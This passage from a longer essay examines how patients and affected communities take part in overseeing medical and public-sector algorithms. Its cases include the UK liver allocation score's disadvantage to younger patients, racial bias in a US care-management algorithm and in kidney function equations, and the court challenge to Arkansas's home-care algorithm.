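Narayanan, Wang and colleagues, in *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, explain that the developers chose the five-year cap because longer follow-up data were not readily available. They point out that the cap also undermines the score's purpose, which is to measure how much a patient would benefit from a transplant. About 85% of patients survive five years after a transplant, so the score predicts roughly the same survival (about 4.5 years) for most groups. Differences in score therefore mainly reflect urgency, or how soon patients would die without a transplant.

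### What the official monitoring measured

According to its page on the *National Liver Offering Scheme*, NHS Blood and Transplant expected the scheme to increase the years of life gained from donated livers and reduce deaths on the waiting list. Its statisticians have since monitored who joins the list, who receives offers and transplants, who dies waiting, and how many patients survive for ninety days and one year after a transplant. These measures are better for assessing deaths on the waiting list than years of life gained, because a one-year survival rate will not show whether a 30-year-old has missed out on decades of life.

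The early results were good. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Thirty-Six Month Review*, from April 2021, compares patients who joined the list before and after the change. The share who died or became too ill for a transplant within three months fell from 6% to 3%, and the share who received a transplant in that time rose from 43% to just under 50%. Early deaths and removals from the list fell in every age group, which is important evidence against the idea that the scheme saved older patients by letting more young ones die.

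The same review found a statistically significant change in the age mix of people receiving livers through the scheme (p=0.0005), but not among people receiving livers that doctors still allocated locally (p=0.14). This suggests that the scheme caused the change, although there were far fewer local transplants, so a similar change there would have been harder to detect. The review's summary lists the change alongside changes in blood group matching and transplant centres, but does not state which ages gained or discuss whether the change was fair.

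Later figures are less encouraging. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, from October 2025, reports that the share of patients who died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list ranged from 6% to 12% in different years of the scheme, compared with 10% to 11% before it. These figures don't show that the score stopped working, because the pandemic disrupted transplants, and the British Liver Trust (2023) said that 50% more adults were waiting than in 2019/20. But the early fall in deaths is no longer enough to defend the scheme.

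Monitoring did help correct another fault. For the first three years, the score rarely allocated livers to patients with liver cancer. The 2021 review had found that deaths and removals fell for every type of patient except those with the main form of liver cancer, and NHS Blood and Transplant recalculated the score in October 2022. Attia, Rowe and Harrison (2023) drew attention to the score's odd predictions in a letter to *The Lancet*, *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*. Narayanan and colleagues explain that the model predicted a patient with cancer would live longer without a transplant than an otherwise identical patient without cancer.

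The developers had built separate models for the two kinds of patient from different data, so nobody could see the fault by reading either model's formula. An analyst had to run simulated patients through both. A cancer patient could not have done this or known that others with cancer were also waiting unusually long.

The reviews also record a software fault introduced on 11 September 2019, when NHS Blood and Transplant updated its kidney and pancreas schemes. An untested change altered which patients appeared in the liver rankings, and staff removed it eight days later. Patients probably could not have noticed the fault.

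### Who raised the age effect first

The patient group made the earliest dated objection in 2015, when it told the health service that "Capping survival at five years in effect diminishes the benefits for younger patients". It added that young adults would have to compete directly with older ones, and that long waits would damage their careers and family lives.

The group read the proposal and worked out what a five-year limit would do. Nobody had yet received a score, so the group was not reporting a harm that its members had experienced. A statistician could have reached the same conclusion. The point about careers and families drew more on patients' own knowledge and concerned a loss that survival data do not record.

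Official statisticians recorded the change in age mix in 2021. The effect on waiting times became public in August 2023, when BBC News' *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants* reported that younger patients were waiting an average of 156 days longer than patients over 60. Before the scheme, patients aged 26 to 39 had waited an average of 172 days, about 40 days longer than the over-60s. These figures indicate that the gap had roughly quadrupled, which is a narrower claim than the headline.

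Waiting times alone cannot show that the score caused the gap. Younger patients tend to have different diseases, and some of them wait on a separate pathway for rarer conditions, which ranks people by waiting time instead of by the score. In 2024, researchers separated the effect of age more clearly by calculating how the score would affect each age group. They used synthetic data and the records of 1,808 people with chronic liver disease whom the transplant unit in Edinburgh had assessed. The table gives the median for each measure.

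| | Aged 25 to 49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of liver disease (British scale) | 56 | 56 |
| Predicted survival without a transplant | 861 days | 263 days |
| Predicted survival with a transplant, up to five years | 1,573 days | 1,599 days |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

The two groups were equally ill by the British scale and by two others used abroad, yet the older group's median score was almost twice as high. Nearly all the difference came from predicted survival without a transplant. Some older patients could score high enough to expect an offer with disease too mild to qualify for the waiting list, whereas many younger patients needed exceptionally severe disease to score as high.

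The study supports the patient group's prediction, but it also raises the question, which the group had not asked, of whether younger people survive more than three times as long without a transplant, as the score predicts. If they do, they are rightly ranked as less urgent, and only the cap counts unfairly against them. If not, the score fails even by its own standard. The researchers warned that biases in the waiting-list data might make the predictions inaccurate. For example, doctors may have given the sickest young patients livers early under the old system, leaving few records of how long such patients survive without one.

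Narayanan and colleagues quote Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, who told the Financial Times in November 2023 that it was "impossible" for anyone under 45 to score high enough for priority. The Edinburgh results suggest that people under 45 could, but only if they were extremely ill.

One patient, Sarah Meredith, managed to examine the score herself. She was 31 and had cystic fibrosis, and she learned by accident that an algorithm was ranking her. When she asked the health service to explain it, staff repeatedly told her that she would not understand. She then found an online calculator, built by the surgeon Ewen Harrison and his team, that showed her how the score disadvantaged younger patients. She could not have seen this without the calculator, because patients otherwise know only that they have not been called.

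### Whether the health service missed the effect or accepted it

The health service had received the warning three years before the scheme began. It is unclear whether the developers considered the warning and rejected it, or failed to see how large the effect would be. Narayanan and colleagues suspect the developers failed to see its size. They note that the developers discussed the five-year cap in a 2024 paper without mentioning that it lowers younger patients' priority.

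By August 2023 NHS Blood and Transplant was defending the result. Its chief nurse, Olive McGowan, told BBC News that the service had to stop patients dying on the waiting list and give livers to those most in need. The president of the British Transplantation Society, Krishna Menon, said the algorithm could change but that any adjustment in favour of one group would disadvantage another. From then on, the disagreement was mainly about values. About 700 people were waiting for a liver and 69 had died waiting in the previous year, so giving a liver to one patient made another wait longer.

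Patients and some surgeons thought that counting early deaths left out too much. Nigel Heaton, a liver surgeon, told the BBC that his younger patients deteriorated while they waited, which made a successful transplant less likely. Monitoring could test that claim. He also made a moral argument for giving them priority, which monitoring could not settle. He said that these patients had done nothing to cause their disease, whereas others had damaged their livers through drink or drugs.

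### What the review of the liver scheme recommended

NHS Blood and Transplant began a formal review of the scheme and asked for patients' opinions. The British Liver Trust held focus groups with patients and families and advertised a survey in *Your voice matters* (2025). Seven patient organisations submitted a joint statement in April 2025, and 103 people signed it in a week. According to PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), the organisations wanted independent experts to review the calculation. They also wanted the service to reconsider how it used age, count years of life beyond the five-year cap, and publish the results of the consultation.

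They also wanted the scheme to consider patients' quality of life while waiting. One patient, who received a transplant at 46, described itching so constant that sleep was almost impossible. Another, who was 39 at transplant, had been too ill to work and had waited more than three years. Neither problem would appear in a count of deaths, and a patient with unbearable symptoms but a low risk of dying could remain near the bottom of the list.

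The review committee presented draft recommendations to patients and charities in September 2025. PSC Support's *NLOS*, a response to that draft, shows that the committee had moved towards the critics. The draft recommended a score based on need, which would include quality of life if researchers could develop a reliable way to measure it, and advised against using age as an unadjusted variable. It also proposed an appeals process and a calculator that would let people work out their own priority.

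A score based on need would address only part of the 2015 objection. Younger and older patients in the Edinburgh data were equally ill, so a score based on severity alone would treat them alike. It would not give a 30-year-old extra credit for the decades a transplant might add, as counting beyond five years would. The committee's approach therefore treats the ages more equally than the patient groups' request, which would favour the young.

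PSC Support represents people with a bile duct disease that is typically diagnosed in patients in their twenties or thirties. It complained that changes agreed under the existing scheme had not been implemented for more than five years. In December 2025, Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead its implementation. Rowe was one of the researchers who had criticised the score in *The Lancet*. By then the service had agreed to redesign the scheme, ten years after the patient group's warning, but patients were still waiting under the old score.

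Patients and doctors have since changed another allocation rule. Children used to rank behind adults for hearts from donors aged 16 or over, and waited five times longer. On 2 December 2026 NHS Blood and Transplant said it would give children much higher priority from the following week, after pressure from doctors and families, according to The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026). The old rule stated its order of priority openly, so families could object to it without first working out how a score worked.

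### A harm that patients could not see

Many health systems in the United States use software to choose patients for extra care, such as visits from specialist nurses and help with appointments. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one widely used product, the software mentioned earlier that used the cost of care as a proxy for need. It ranked patients by their predicted cost for the coming year and did not use race.

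The researchers obtained the scores, insurance claims and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large teaching hospital. They first compared the predictions with actual costs and found that the predictions were about equally accurate for both groups. They then compared the scores with patients' health, which they measured by counting active chronic illnesses and checking readings such as blood pressure and blood sugar.

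Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. Near the threshold for automatic enrolment in the programme (the top 3% of scores), Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8. Care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of illnesses, partly because Black patients had less access to care and received less of it. The software therefore underestimated the needs of patients who had received too little treatment.

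To estimate the effect, the researchers simulated moving sicker Black patients ahead of healthier white ones until the patients at the threshold were equally ill. The share of automatically enrolled patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The second figure depends on illness count being the right measure of need, and two people with four illnesses each may need different amounts of help. But the disparity also appeared in the other measures of health, so using a different measure would probably not remove it.

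A patient whom the software did not select would not have known that she had a score, let alone that a healthier white patient had the same one. Doctors could refer some patients with lower scores, but this corrected only a small part of the disparity. Each doctor saw only their own patients, and the pattern appeared only when thousands of patients were compared.

The developer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. It then worked with the researchers to test a version that predicted a mixture of health and cost, which reduced the measure of bias by 84%. The expert audit found the harm, identified its cause and tested a correction without involving patients, but it needed researchers who questioned whether cost was the right thing to predict. Patients could have raised that question too if anyone had told them how the software defined need, since many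 would have known people who avoided the doctor because of the expense.

### The race adjustment in kidney tests

Doctors usually estimate how well the kidneys filter blood from the patient's age, sex and level of creatinine, a waste product. A widely used American equation from 2009 also multiplied the result by 1.159 if the patient was Black. A higher result means healthier kidneys. Laboratories often printed two results on the same report, one for Black patients and one for everyone else, so anyone reading it could see the different treatment.

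The adjustment could delay a transplant. American patients can start to build up waiting time for a kidney when their result falls to 20 or below. If the equation gave 18 for a white patient, it gave 20.9 for a Black patient with the same age, sex and creatinine level, so only the white patient could start building up waiting time.

The developers had based the adjustment on direct measurements of filtration, which were higher on average in Black participants than in other participants with the same creatinine, age and sex. Medical students, clinicians and patients objected to using race this way, and students campaigned for their teaching hospitals to stop. A hospital in Boston dropped the adjustment in 2017 and others followed. In 2020 the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology set up a task force, which included patients. In September 2021 it recommended a new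 equation without race.

Part of this dispute was factual. In *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race* (2021), Inker and colleagues tested the options against direct measurements of kidney filtration. The median errors below are in millilitres per minute for a standard body size.

| Equation | Black participants | Other participants |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 equation with the race adjustment | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
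| 2009 equation with the adjustment left out | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
| 2021 equation without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |

The adjusted equation overestimated Black patients' kidney function, as critics said, but defenders were also right that simply leaving out the adjustment would make those patients' estimates less accurate. The new equation underestimated Black patients' kidney function instead, with a typical error no smaller than before, and it made the error for other patients larger.

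Choosing between these equations requires judging which errors do more harm. An estimate that is too high can delay specialist care and a place on the transplant list, while one that is too low can lead a doctor to prescribe too little of a drug or prevent a healthy person from donating a kidney. Many critics also objected on principle. Race is a social category from which a doctor can learn little about an individual's body, and there is no obvious way to enter a patient with one Black parent and one white parent. Someone could also accept every number in the table and still object to a hospital treating patients differently by race.

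Inker and colleagues also tested equations that added cystatin C, another substance in the blood. Without using race, these equations were more accurate than the new creatinine equation, and their errors differed less between Black and other participants. The task force recommended wider use of cystatin C testing.

The students and patients had challenged an adjustment that its developers had published and specialists had treated as a technical choice. The change also led to a remedy for individuals. The American transplant network banned race-based estimates in 2022, and from January 2023 it required hospitals to search for Black patients whom the adjustment had delayed and to restore their lost waiting time. By March 2024 more than 14,300 people had gained an average of about two years, the Associated Press reported. Hospitals could restore the time because old laboratory results showed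 when each person would have qualified, but the correction could not help people who had died before it began.

### How patients take part in overseeing health AI

Most hospitals that review AI do so through internal committees of clinicians, managers and data specialists. In a 2023 survey of American hospitals, Nong and colleagues found that 65% used predictive models. Of those, 61% had tested a model's accuracy on their own patients, but only 44% had tested for bias. A patient representative on a committee can ask why nobody has tested for bias, but can't provide the results that a test would.

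Some health bodies include patients in their advisory or governance groups. NHS Blood and Transplant has recruited patient partners for the advisory groups for each solid organ, and Manas reports that these groups now need a patient partner present to reach a quorum. The other members can still outvote the patient partners. A health service in Auckland, New Zealand, has set up an AI governance group that includes Māori and consumer members, clinicians and technical staff.

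The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, designed a way to involve patients before developers build a system. Its *Algorithmic impact assessment: a case study in healthcare* (2022) describes the process, which is for companies and researchers who want to use a planned national collection of NHS medical images. Applicants first list the harms their product might cause. They then present the project to a workshop of patients and members of the public, who suggest harms and benefits the applicants have missed. The applicants revise their assessment, and a committee considers it when deciding whether to give them the data.

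The timing gives patients' comments more weight than the public's comments had in Ofqual's consultation, because an applicant who ignores a serious concern may not get the images. But patients in the workshop still only advise, and they discuss a product that does not yet exist. They might well ask whether cost is a fair measure of need, but they could not have found that Black patients at the threshold had one more chronic illness than white patients with the same score.

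Indigenous organisations have gone further by claiming the right to decide who may use their people's data. First Nations in Canada developed principles of ownership, control, access and possession for their data in the 1990s. The Chiefs of Ontario, an organisation of First Nations leaders, has an agreement with the health research institute ICES under which a First Nations committee reviews proposals to use data that identify First Nations people. A committee that withholds approval can stop a project before anyone trains a model.

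Ontario's Black Health Equity Working Group proposed a similar arrangement in 2021. Under its EGAP (engagement, governance, access and protection) framework, boards drawn from Black communities would decide how institutions collect and use those communities' health data. Each institution can adopt or ignore the framework, whereas the First Nations committee works under an agreement.

A community board that controls data can prevent some harms that an audit would only measure later, such as research the community considers degrading. But if the board refuses to share records that would reveal unequal treatment, that treatment could go undetected. Obermeyer and colleagues could not have compared Black and white patients without data on race. A board could manage this risk by approving an audit while refusing commercial uses of the same records. How institutions choose a board's members affects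 whose judgement the board applies.

No published evaluation of these arrangements reports how many harms patients identified, how many of those investigators confirmed, and how many the technical reviewers had already found. The accounts describe who sits on a committee, how a workshop runs or which principles a community has adopted. They give good reasons to expect that patients will raise different questions, but they don't measure how often those questions uncover a real harm.

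Health services could start collecting that evidence with little extra work. Committees already keep minutes, so they could note who raised each concern and review it a year after the system goes live. NHS Blood and Transplant could also publish the responses to its 2015 consultation and check every prediction in them against the scheme's results.

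## Who speaks for the affected groups, and what taking part costs them

A hospital committee that records who raised each concern still has to decide which patients can join. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023), a review by Delgado and colleagues of 80 participatory AI projects, found that project leaders identified and chose the participants in 74 of them. Leaders of only six projects built relationships with a community and used these to help choose participants.

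### Four ways to fill a panel

An organiser can invite anyone who is interested, ask organisations to nominate people, set quotas for demographic groups, or draw names at random.

| Method | Whom it tends to leave out | To whom members answer |
|---|---|---|
| Open invitation | People who don't hear about it, have no spare time or distrust the organiser | Nobody |
| Nomination by organisations | People who belong to no organisation or disagree with its leaders | The organisation that nominated them |
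| Demographic quotas | Groups for which the organiser set no quota | Nobody, unless the group chose them |
| Random selection | Small groups, and people who decline the invitation | Nobody |

An open invitation attracts people with grievances, which may have happened in the Uber audit. This helps to find faults, but it makes the panel a poor guide to how common those faults are.

Of these methods, only nomination normally makes members answerable to anyone in the group, and that depends on the organisation. Tenants in a union can vote out a leader who misrepresents them, but people who use a charity's services usually can't remove its trustees. Working through a few organisations also narrows the range of opinion. *Terms of Care* (2026), a study of data governance with three disability organisations, acknowledges that this design gave it depth but limited the breadth of perspectives.

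Random selection stops the organiser from picking sympathetic people, but those invited can still decline. If carers make up 30% of claimants and accept invitations half as often as everyone else, they will be only about 18% of the people who agree to serve. Organisers of citizens' assemblies often correct for this by inviting people at random and then using quotas to choose among those who accept.

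### Presence and authority on a small panel

If 2% of a city's residents use wheelchairs, a panel of 12 residents drawn at random has about a 78% chance (0.98^12) of including no wheelchair user.

| Panel size | No wheelchair user | Exactly one | Two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 78% | 19% | 2% |
| 50 | 36% | 37% | 26% |
| 149 | 5% | 15% | 80% |

The last column matters because one wheelchair user can't show whether others would agree with her. The city would need 149 members for a 95% chance of including at least one wheelchair user.

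The result also depends on whom the city draws from. If wheelchair users are 20% of the people who apply for adapted housing, a panel of 12 drawn at random from those applicants has only a 7% chance of including no wheelchair users. A panel that reviews housing software should therefore be drawn from people who apply for housing, including those the city rejected.

A quota can put someone on the panel without giving them authority to speak for others. A wheelchair user on the panel needs no such authority to report that the application form has no question about door widths, because staff can check the form. But if the city offers to add the question on condition that the panel accepts the software, she would be bargaining for people who did not choose her and cannot replace her. Her opinions may also differ from theirs, since even in DIVE, the image-rating study, raters of the same ethnicity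 agreed with each other only slightly more than raters in general did.

An organiser could reserve seats by quota, let the group's own organisations fill some of them, and draw the rest at random from affected people. The panel would then include some members who answer to a group and some who are independent of its leaders.

### Whom projects recruit in practice

In *RelAItionship Building*, Kim, Balloli and colleagues (2025) examined how 37 AI projects recruited participants, and interviewed five researchers who had experience of recruiting. Many projects used more than one method. Twenty-two recruited through organisations, 17 through advertisements, websites, social media or similar channels, ten through personal networks and six at events. Researchers started the recruitment in 24 projects and participants in five. Only 17 projects documented how they had recruited every participating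 group.

Kim and colleagues chose projects for variety. Of these, 24 recruited people who would use a system's results, 23 recruited people who supplied or labelled data, and only 14 recruited people about whom the system would make decisions. Because of how the projects were chosen, the last figure can't be used to estimate how often projects neglect such people. In one project, for example, volunteers identified animals in photographs from the Serengeti, so the system made no decisions about people.

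The five researchers relied heavily on people they already knew. One described a colleague who had emailed dozens of local non-profits without starting a collaboration. Another made cold calls anyway, to avoid "just talking to the same people with the same interests". A third had left out a group because getting permission to include it could have added years to the study. Kim and colleagues found the five through their own networks and did not interview community groups, who might explain differently why the emails led to no collaborations.

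Some projects use stand-ins for affected people. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* mentions a company that asked employees to represent demographic groups and a health chatbot project that used actors trained to play patients. In *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, Pandey and Saxena (2026) describe a similar substitution in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where software scores families reported for possible child maltreatment. The county says it sought the community's input, including at six meetings about the project. Its process evaluation lists agency staff, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a judge among the stakeholders, but Pandey and Saxena found no affected families named as participants.

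Families may still have attended some of the meetings. Pandey and Saxena read documents but interviewed no one, and they list nothing written by a community group in Allegheny. But even a service provider who knows the families well may depend on the county for contracts and hesitate to criticise it.

Recruiters can also overlook people who affect AI systems without any formal agreement. Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor (2025) interviewed 12 of them for *Secondary Stakeholders in AI*, recruiting researchers, developers, activists and data workers through online groups, mailing lists and moderators' forums. They argue that people must first know they are taking part, then be able to agree or refuse, and finally have some influence over the result. One volunteer moderator knew that companies trained language models on her online community's posts, but she had no real chance to refuse because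 she could withhold her own work only by leaving the community.

These interviews are weak evidence about benefit claimants or rejected job applicants, because Ajmani and colleagues recruited people who worked on AI or its data. But the researchers' first condition also applies to claimants and applicants.

### When members of a group disagree

Discussion does not always produce a common position. In *The urban right to AI*, Mushkani (2026) asked two groups of Montréal residents, 12 in one study and 28 in another, to judge pictures of streets. The residents agreed more about some visible features than about whether a street was inclusive. Structured discussion brought them closer together on some criteria, but disagreement remained.

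A summary can hide such differences. Mushkani also worked with 30 community organisations to adapt an image generator to local preferences, then asked residents to compare its pictures with the original's. Of 2,100 judgements, 700 favoured the adapted version, 300 favoured the original and 1,100 were neutral. Someone who left out the neutral answers could report that 70% preferred the adapted version, although only a third of all judgements favoured it. *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI* (2026) warns that recruiting more varied people doesn't solve this problem if developers then reduce their answers to a single average.

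The majority of a group can also outvote a minority within it. Suppose a benefits office wants to replace its written form with a telephone interview and consults ten disabled claimants. Eight find writing difficult and welcome the change, but two are deaf and could no longer apply. If the panel votes, the change passes by eight to two, and the office can announce that disabled people support it.

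Before voting, the panel should find out what the disagreement is about. These members have different needs, so the office could keep the form and add the interview. If members disagreed about a fact, such as whether speech software understands people who stammer, someone could test it. When the disagreement is about values, such as whether software should score claimants at all, the panel should publish each position with its reasons, the number of members who hold it and the people who would bear the consequences. Mushkani proposes that cities keep "disagreement logs" for a similar purpose.

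Letting any member block a change would protect the deaf claimants, but it would also let someone block a change over a trivial objection. A panel could let members block a change only when it would shut some people out of the service.

People can also disagree about who speaks for a whole city. At a Detroit council meeting in 2020, the organiser Tawana Petty condemned the use of face recognition against Black residents. Councillor James Tate replied on behalf of crime victims, who he said wanted the police to have every possible tool. Detroit is majority Black, so the two groups overlap. Pandey and Saxena criticise Tate for treating a charge of racial injustice as one preference to weigh against others. But Tate was an elected official, and residents who wanted the technology also had a claim to representation. Neither speech is evidence of how many residents agreed with the speaker.

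### Participation washing and the case for brief consultation

In *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) warn against "participation-washing", in which organisations use people's involvement to make a project look legitimate while exploiting their work or ignoring their advice. They distinguish three kinds of participation: participation as work, such as labelling images; as consultation, in which designers ask for opinions during a short project; and as justice, which requires a long partnership. *Power to the People?* (2022) describes a similar complaint from May 1968, a French poster that conjugates the verb "participate" and ends with "they profit".

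The review by Delgado and colleagues supports much of this criticism. All 80 projects let participants influence the user interface, but only eight let them influence the model, for example by commenting on the data it used or the threshold for a decision. Sixty-eight projects asked people about their preferences or values through methods such as surveys, interviews and role-play, and 57 of these asked only once. Eight projects involved people in order to shape the system's scope and purpose, though a later paper incorrectly reported ten.

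Other collections show different results. In Mushkani's *Voices in the Loop*, 85 of 131 projects involved participants in defining the problem, but Mushkani had excluded projects that gave participants no influence over decisions. *Scenarios in Computing Research* (2025) applied Delgado and colleagues' scale to 59 studies that used imagined futures to explore technology. Consultation was the most common level, with 21 studies, but 17 reached the higher level of collaboration. Control of an imagined future is probably easier to share than control of a product a company plans to sell.

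Participation can be shallow even when the staff involved mean well. Staff at commercial AI labs interviewed for *Going public* (2023) worried about exploiting marginalised people, and two of them used the term "participation washing" themselves. Many wanted to give participants more power but faced obstacles within their companies.

Several researchers interviewed by Delgado and colleagues defended limited participation. One said that "participatory" often meant two hours, but argued that this was "better than nothing". Limited participation often does help with finding facts, as the residents in Arnstein's Denver case showed. Even a small, unrepresentative group can reveal a fault that nobody had considered.

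A two-hour meeting is too short to find out how a model's errors are distributed or to negotiate over its use. It can also leave participants worse off if the organisation later cites it as public approval. To reduce that risk, the organisation could publish what participants had the power to change, what they asked for and what it did in response. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026) proposes a "Participation Ledger" that would record people's contributions and their influence on a system over time.

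### Refusing a system instead of improving it

No project in Delgado and colleagues' review let participants rule out AI. This is partly because the review covered only AI projects, so it would have missed any project that dropped AI at the start because participants rejected it. *To Build or Not to Build?* (2026) similarly notes that people are less likely to publish evidence about systems that are never built. But the researchers Delgado and colleagues interviewed also said they could often discuss only how to deploy AI, not whether to.

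Pandey and Saxena argue that official records leave out demands not to use a system. An agency can easily count meetings or list suggestions about data security, but its forms may have no place for the answer "do not use this". An organisation that wants to give people a real chance to refuse has to ask them before it signs a contract with a supplier.

*Frankenstein in the Pipeline* (2026) argues for refusing face recognition. Its objection is that institutions turn faces into measurements and use them to decide whose identity they accept. Equal error rates would not answer this objection, and a more accurate system might extend the practice. It therefore recommends asking why recognition must be the solution, instead of how to improve it.

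It suggests alternatives such as digital credentials that people hold themselves, or letting community members vouch for one another. These could help someone prove her identity to a bank or a benefits office, but they would not help police identify a stranger in a video. Refusing face recognition there would mean giving up some identifications or relying on witnesses, who also make mistakes. A panel considering refusal should compare the system with whatever would replace it, as Amsterdam's return to its caseworkers shows.

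Some people refuse to join the consultation. Kim and colleagues recommend recording refusals and unanswered invitations, because these can show which communities are missing and why. An organiser who reports only participants' opinions may miss the strongest objections.

### What taking part costs

Quotas add to the workload of small groups. If every panel of 12 reserves a seat for a group that is 2% of the population, that group fills about 8% of the seats, so its members have to serve about four times as often as the average resident. Many may be asked to explain the same problems to each new organiser.

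Repeated requests are more tiring when nothing changes. Petty said she was "beyond exhausted" after years of campaigning in Detroit. Pandey and Saxena argue that repeatedly failing to respond to people is a harm in itself, because it wears away their ability to act. One campaigner's exhaustion is limited evidence for that general claim, but it shows why a community might decline the next invitation. One of Kim and colleagues' interviewees said that researchers also face distrust because of what their university has previously done to a community.

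Volunteers also need time to gather information. The nine-member privacy commission in Oakland, California, had no full-time staff to get documents from city departments. A panel without such staff may miss a harm because nobody had time to look for it.

Some work exposes people to distressing material. A former content moderator, whom Ajmani and colleagues call Fiona, said the company had described the job as possibly "slightly challenging" and then had her watch gruesome videos of the war in her home country. She described nightmares, insomnia and suicidal thoughts among the moderators, and later created a support group for them. Asking members of an affected group to search for abuse directed at people like them exposes them to a similar risk, though usually for less time. Another interviewee, who labels therapy sessions for a mental health company, can exchange a session she finds too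 upsetting for a different one. A community-led audit could adopt the same rule.

Retaliation is a greater threat to people who depend on the deployer than to outside auditors, who can study another company if they anger one. A prisoner, for example, can't choose a different parole system. Fear of retaliation may keep critics quiet even if no official would punish them. An independent organisation can collect testimony from many people and remove their names, though in a small group the details of a case may still identify someone.

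### Payment and independence

Sloane and colleagues want organisations to treat participation as work, which means asking for consent, letting people opt out and paying those who contribute. Researchers already pay for interviews. Kim and colleagues gave each interviewee a $50 gift card for an hour, and Ajmani and colleagues gave $25 for about the same time. A standing panel costs more because its members must also read documents, travel and perhaps arrange childcare. One of Kim and colleagues' interviewees said that community organisations also need money for staff and coordination.

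These sums can be small compared with what deployers spend on other advice. Amsterdam spent €35,000 on advice from Deloitte, enough to pay a full Participation Council of 15 people €25 an hour for 93 hours each.

Payment can also cause problems. It may reduce a claimant's means-tested benefits, so organisers should check the rules before offering it. If the deployer can end members' appointments, those who need the fees have the same reason to please it as a commissioned auditor does. Funders may also expect to take part. Some of the researchers in Delgado and colleagues' study faced unexpected demands to include sponsors among the stakeholders.

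Early participatory design partly solved this problem by working with trade unions. Elmqvist and colleagues trace the method to projects that researchers ran with Scandinavian unions in the 1970s. Pandey and Saxena point out that these unions had power independent of the institutions they were trying to influence. A union can pay its own delegate, and its members can replace her if she stops representing them. Few welfare claimants or job applicants have an organisation with that much money or power.

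*AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) proposes paid community steering bodies for high-risk systems, with rights set out in contracts, procurement rules or regulations. A deployer could make such a body more independent by paying a fixed sum in advance to an outside organisation, which would choose and pay the members. The members should also be free to publish what they find, because a deployer that restricts publication may lose the advisers most willing to criticise it, as Ofqual did over its confidentiality agreement.

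## What power affected groups have to change or stop a system

An independent, well-paid panel can correctly identify a harm without changing anything. Its findings lead to a remedy only if someone is required to respond to them and has the authority to act.

### From a reported harm to a remedy

Suppose a benefits office's software misreads a medical condition and cuts payments to 400 people, one of whom complains. Somebody first has to accept the complaint, but in New York, most of the Comptroller's test calls about hiring software never reached the department responsible. The investigator needs the records and enough technical knowledge to find the cause. Someone with authority over the software then has to correct it, find the other 399 people and repay them.

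Legal rights tend to help only the person who complains. European data protection law, for example, lets people contest an important decision that software made alone and ask for a human to review it. If software gets 400 people's payments wrong, and 20 of them appeal and 16 win, the office corrects 16 payments and leaves 384 wrong. The caseworker who upholds an appeal may never learn why the software made the mistake or have anyone to report it to.

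Published cases can't show how most complaints end, because complaints that change nothing are rarely published. But in the published cases, correcting one decision often leaves the system uncorrected, so this is a likely weak point. The American transplant network closed this gap for kidney patients by requiring hospitals to search for everyone whom the race adjustment had delayed. Oakland, California, requires less for police technology. The City of Oakland's *Ordinance Amending Oakland Municipal Code Chapter 9.64* (2021) requires an annual report on each technology, including the results of any internal audits and a summary of residents' complaints, so someone at least has to read the complaints together.

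### How home-care recipients in Arkansas won in court

In 2016 Arkansas began using an algorithm to decide how many hours of home care to give older and disabled people on a Medicaid programme. Nurses had previously used their own judgement. Now a nurse asked a long list of questions, and software used about 60 of the answers to put each person into a category with a fixed number of hours. *What Happens When an Algorithm Cuts Your Health Care* (Lecher, 2018) describes Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy. Her care fell from 56 hours a week to 32, although her condition had not improved.

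Legal Aid of Arkansas, which gives free legal help to people on low incomes, started getting calls from people who had lost hours of care. Each caller knew only about her own cut, but the lawyers heard from many callers and could see a common cause. They sued, which let them question the people who had designed and run the system. They learned that the software supplier had used a version that did not account properly for diabetes. The supplier had also coded cerebral palsy wrongly, which changed the hours of hundreds of people, in most cases reducing them.

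The callers had noticed the harm, but they could not have found the coding errors without the power of a court. The state had apparently not found them either. Some faults were in the questions themselves. One assessor recorded that an amputee had no foot problems, which was literally true and counted against him. Anyone who knew the man would have seen the mistake, but a programmer checking the code would have missed it.

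In May 2018 a state judge struck down the rule that had introduced the algorithm, because the department had not given the public proper notice of the change. The judge ruled only on the notice, not on whether the algorithm was fair or whether software should ever set someone's hours. The department could therefore adopt another scoring method if it announced it correctly, and it later brought in a different assessment. The claimants could prove that the system made errors, but they stopped it by using the department's duty to give notice. People with the same evidence might have lost in a place without such a duty, or without a lawyer willing to spend two years on the case.

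### Boards that advise and boards that can block

A lawsuit usually comes after the harm, but several cities have set up standing bodies that examine police technology before and during its use. The powers of these bodies differ greatly. The table also includes German works councils, which employees elect, because they have a power that the police boards lack.

| Body | Who chooses or creates it | What it can do | Who has the final say |
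|---|---|---|---|
| Palm Springs oversight board | The police department | Report its views to the police | The police department |
| West Midlands Police ethics committee | The force and the elected police and crime commissioner | Advise on data projects and publish its advice | The chief constable |
| Oakland and San Diego privacy boards | City government, under an ordinance | Review each technology and advise the city council | The city council |
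| Los Angeles Police Commission | The mayor appoints five civilians | Set police policy and order reviews by an inspector general | The commission, in most cases |
| German works council | Employees | Withhold agreement to technology that can monitor staff | A conciliation board, if the two sides cannot agree |

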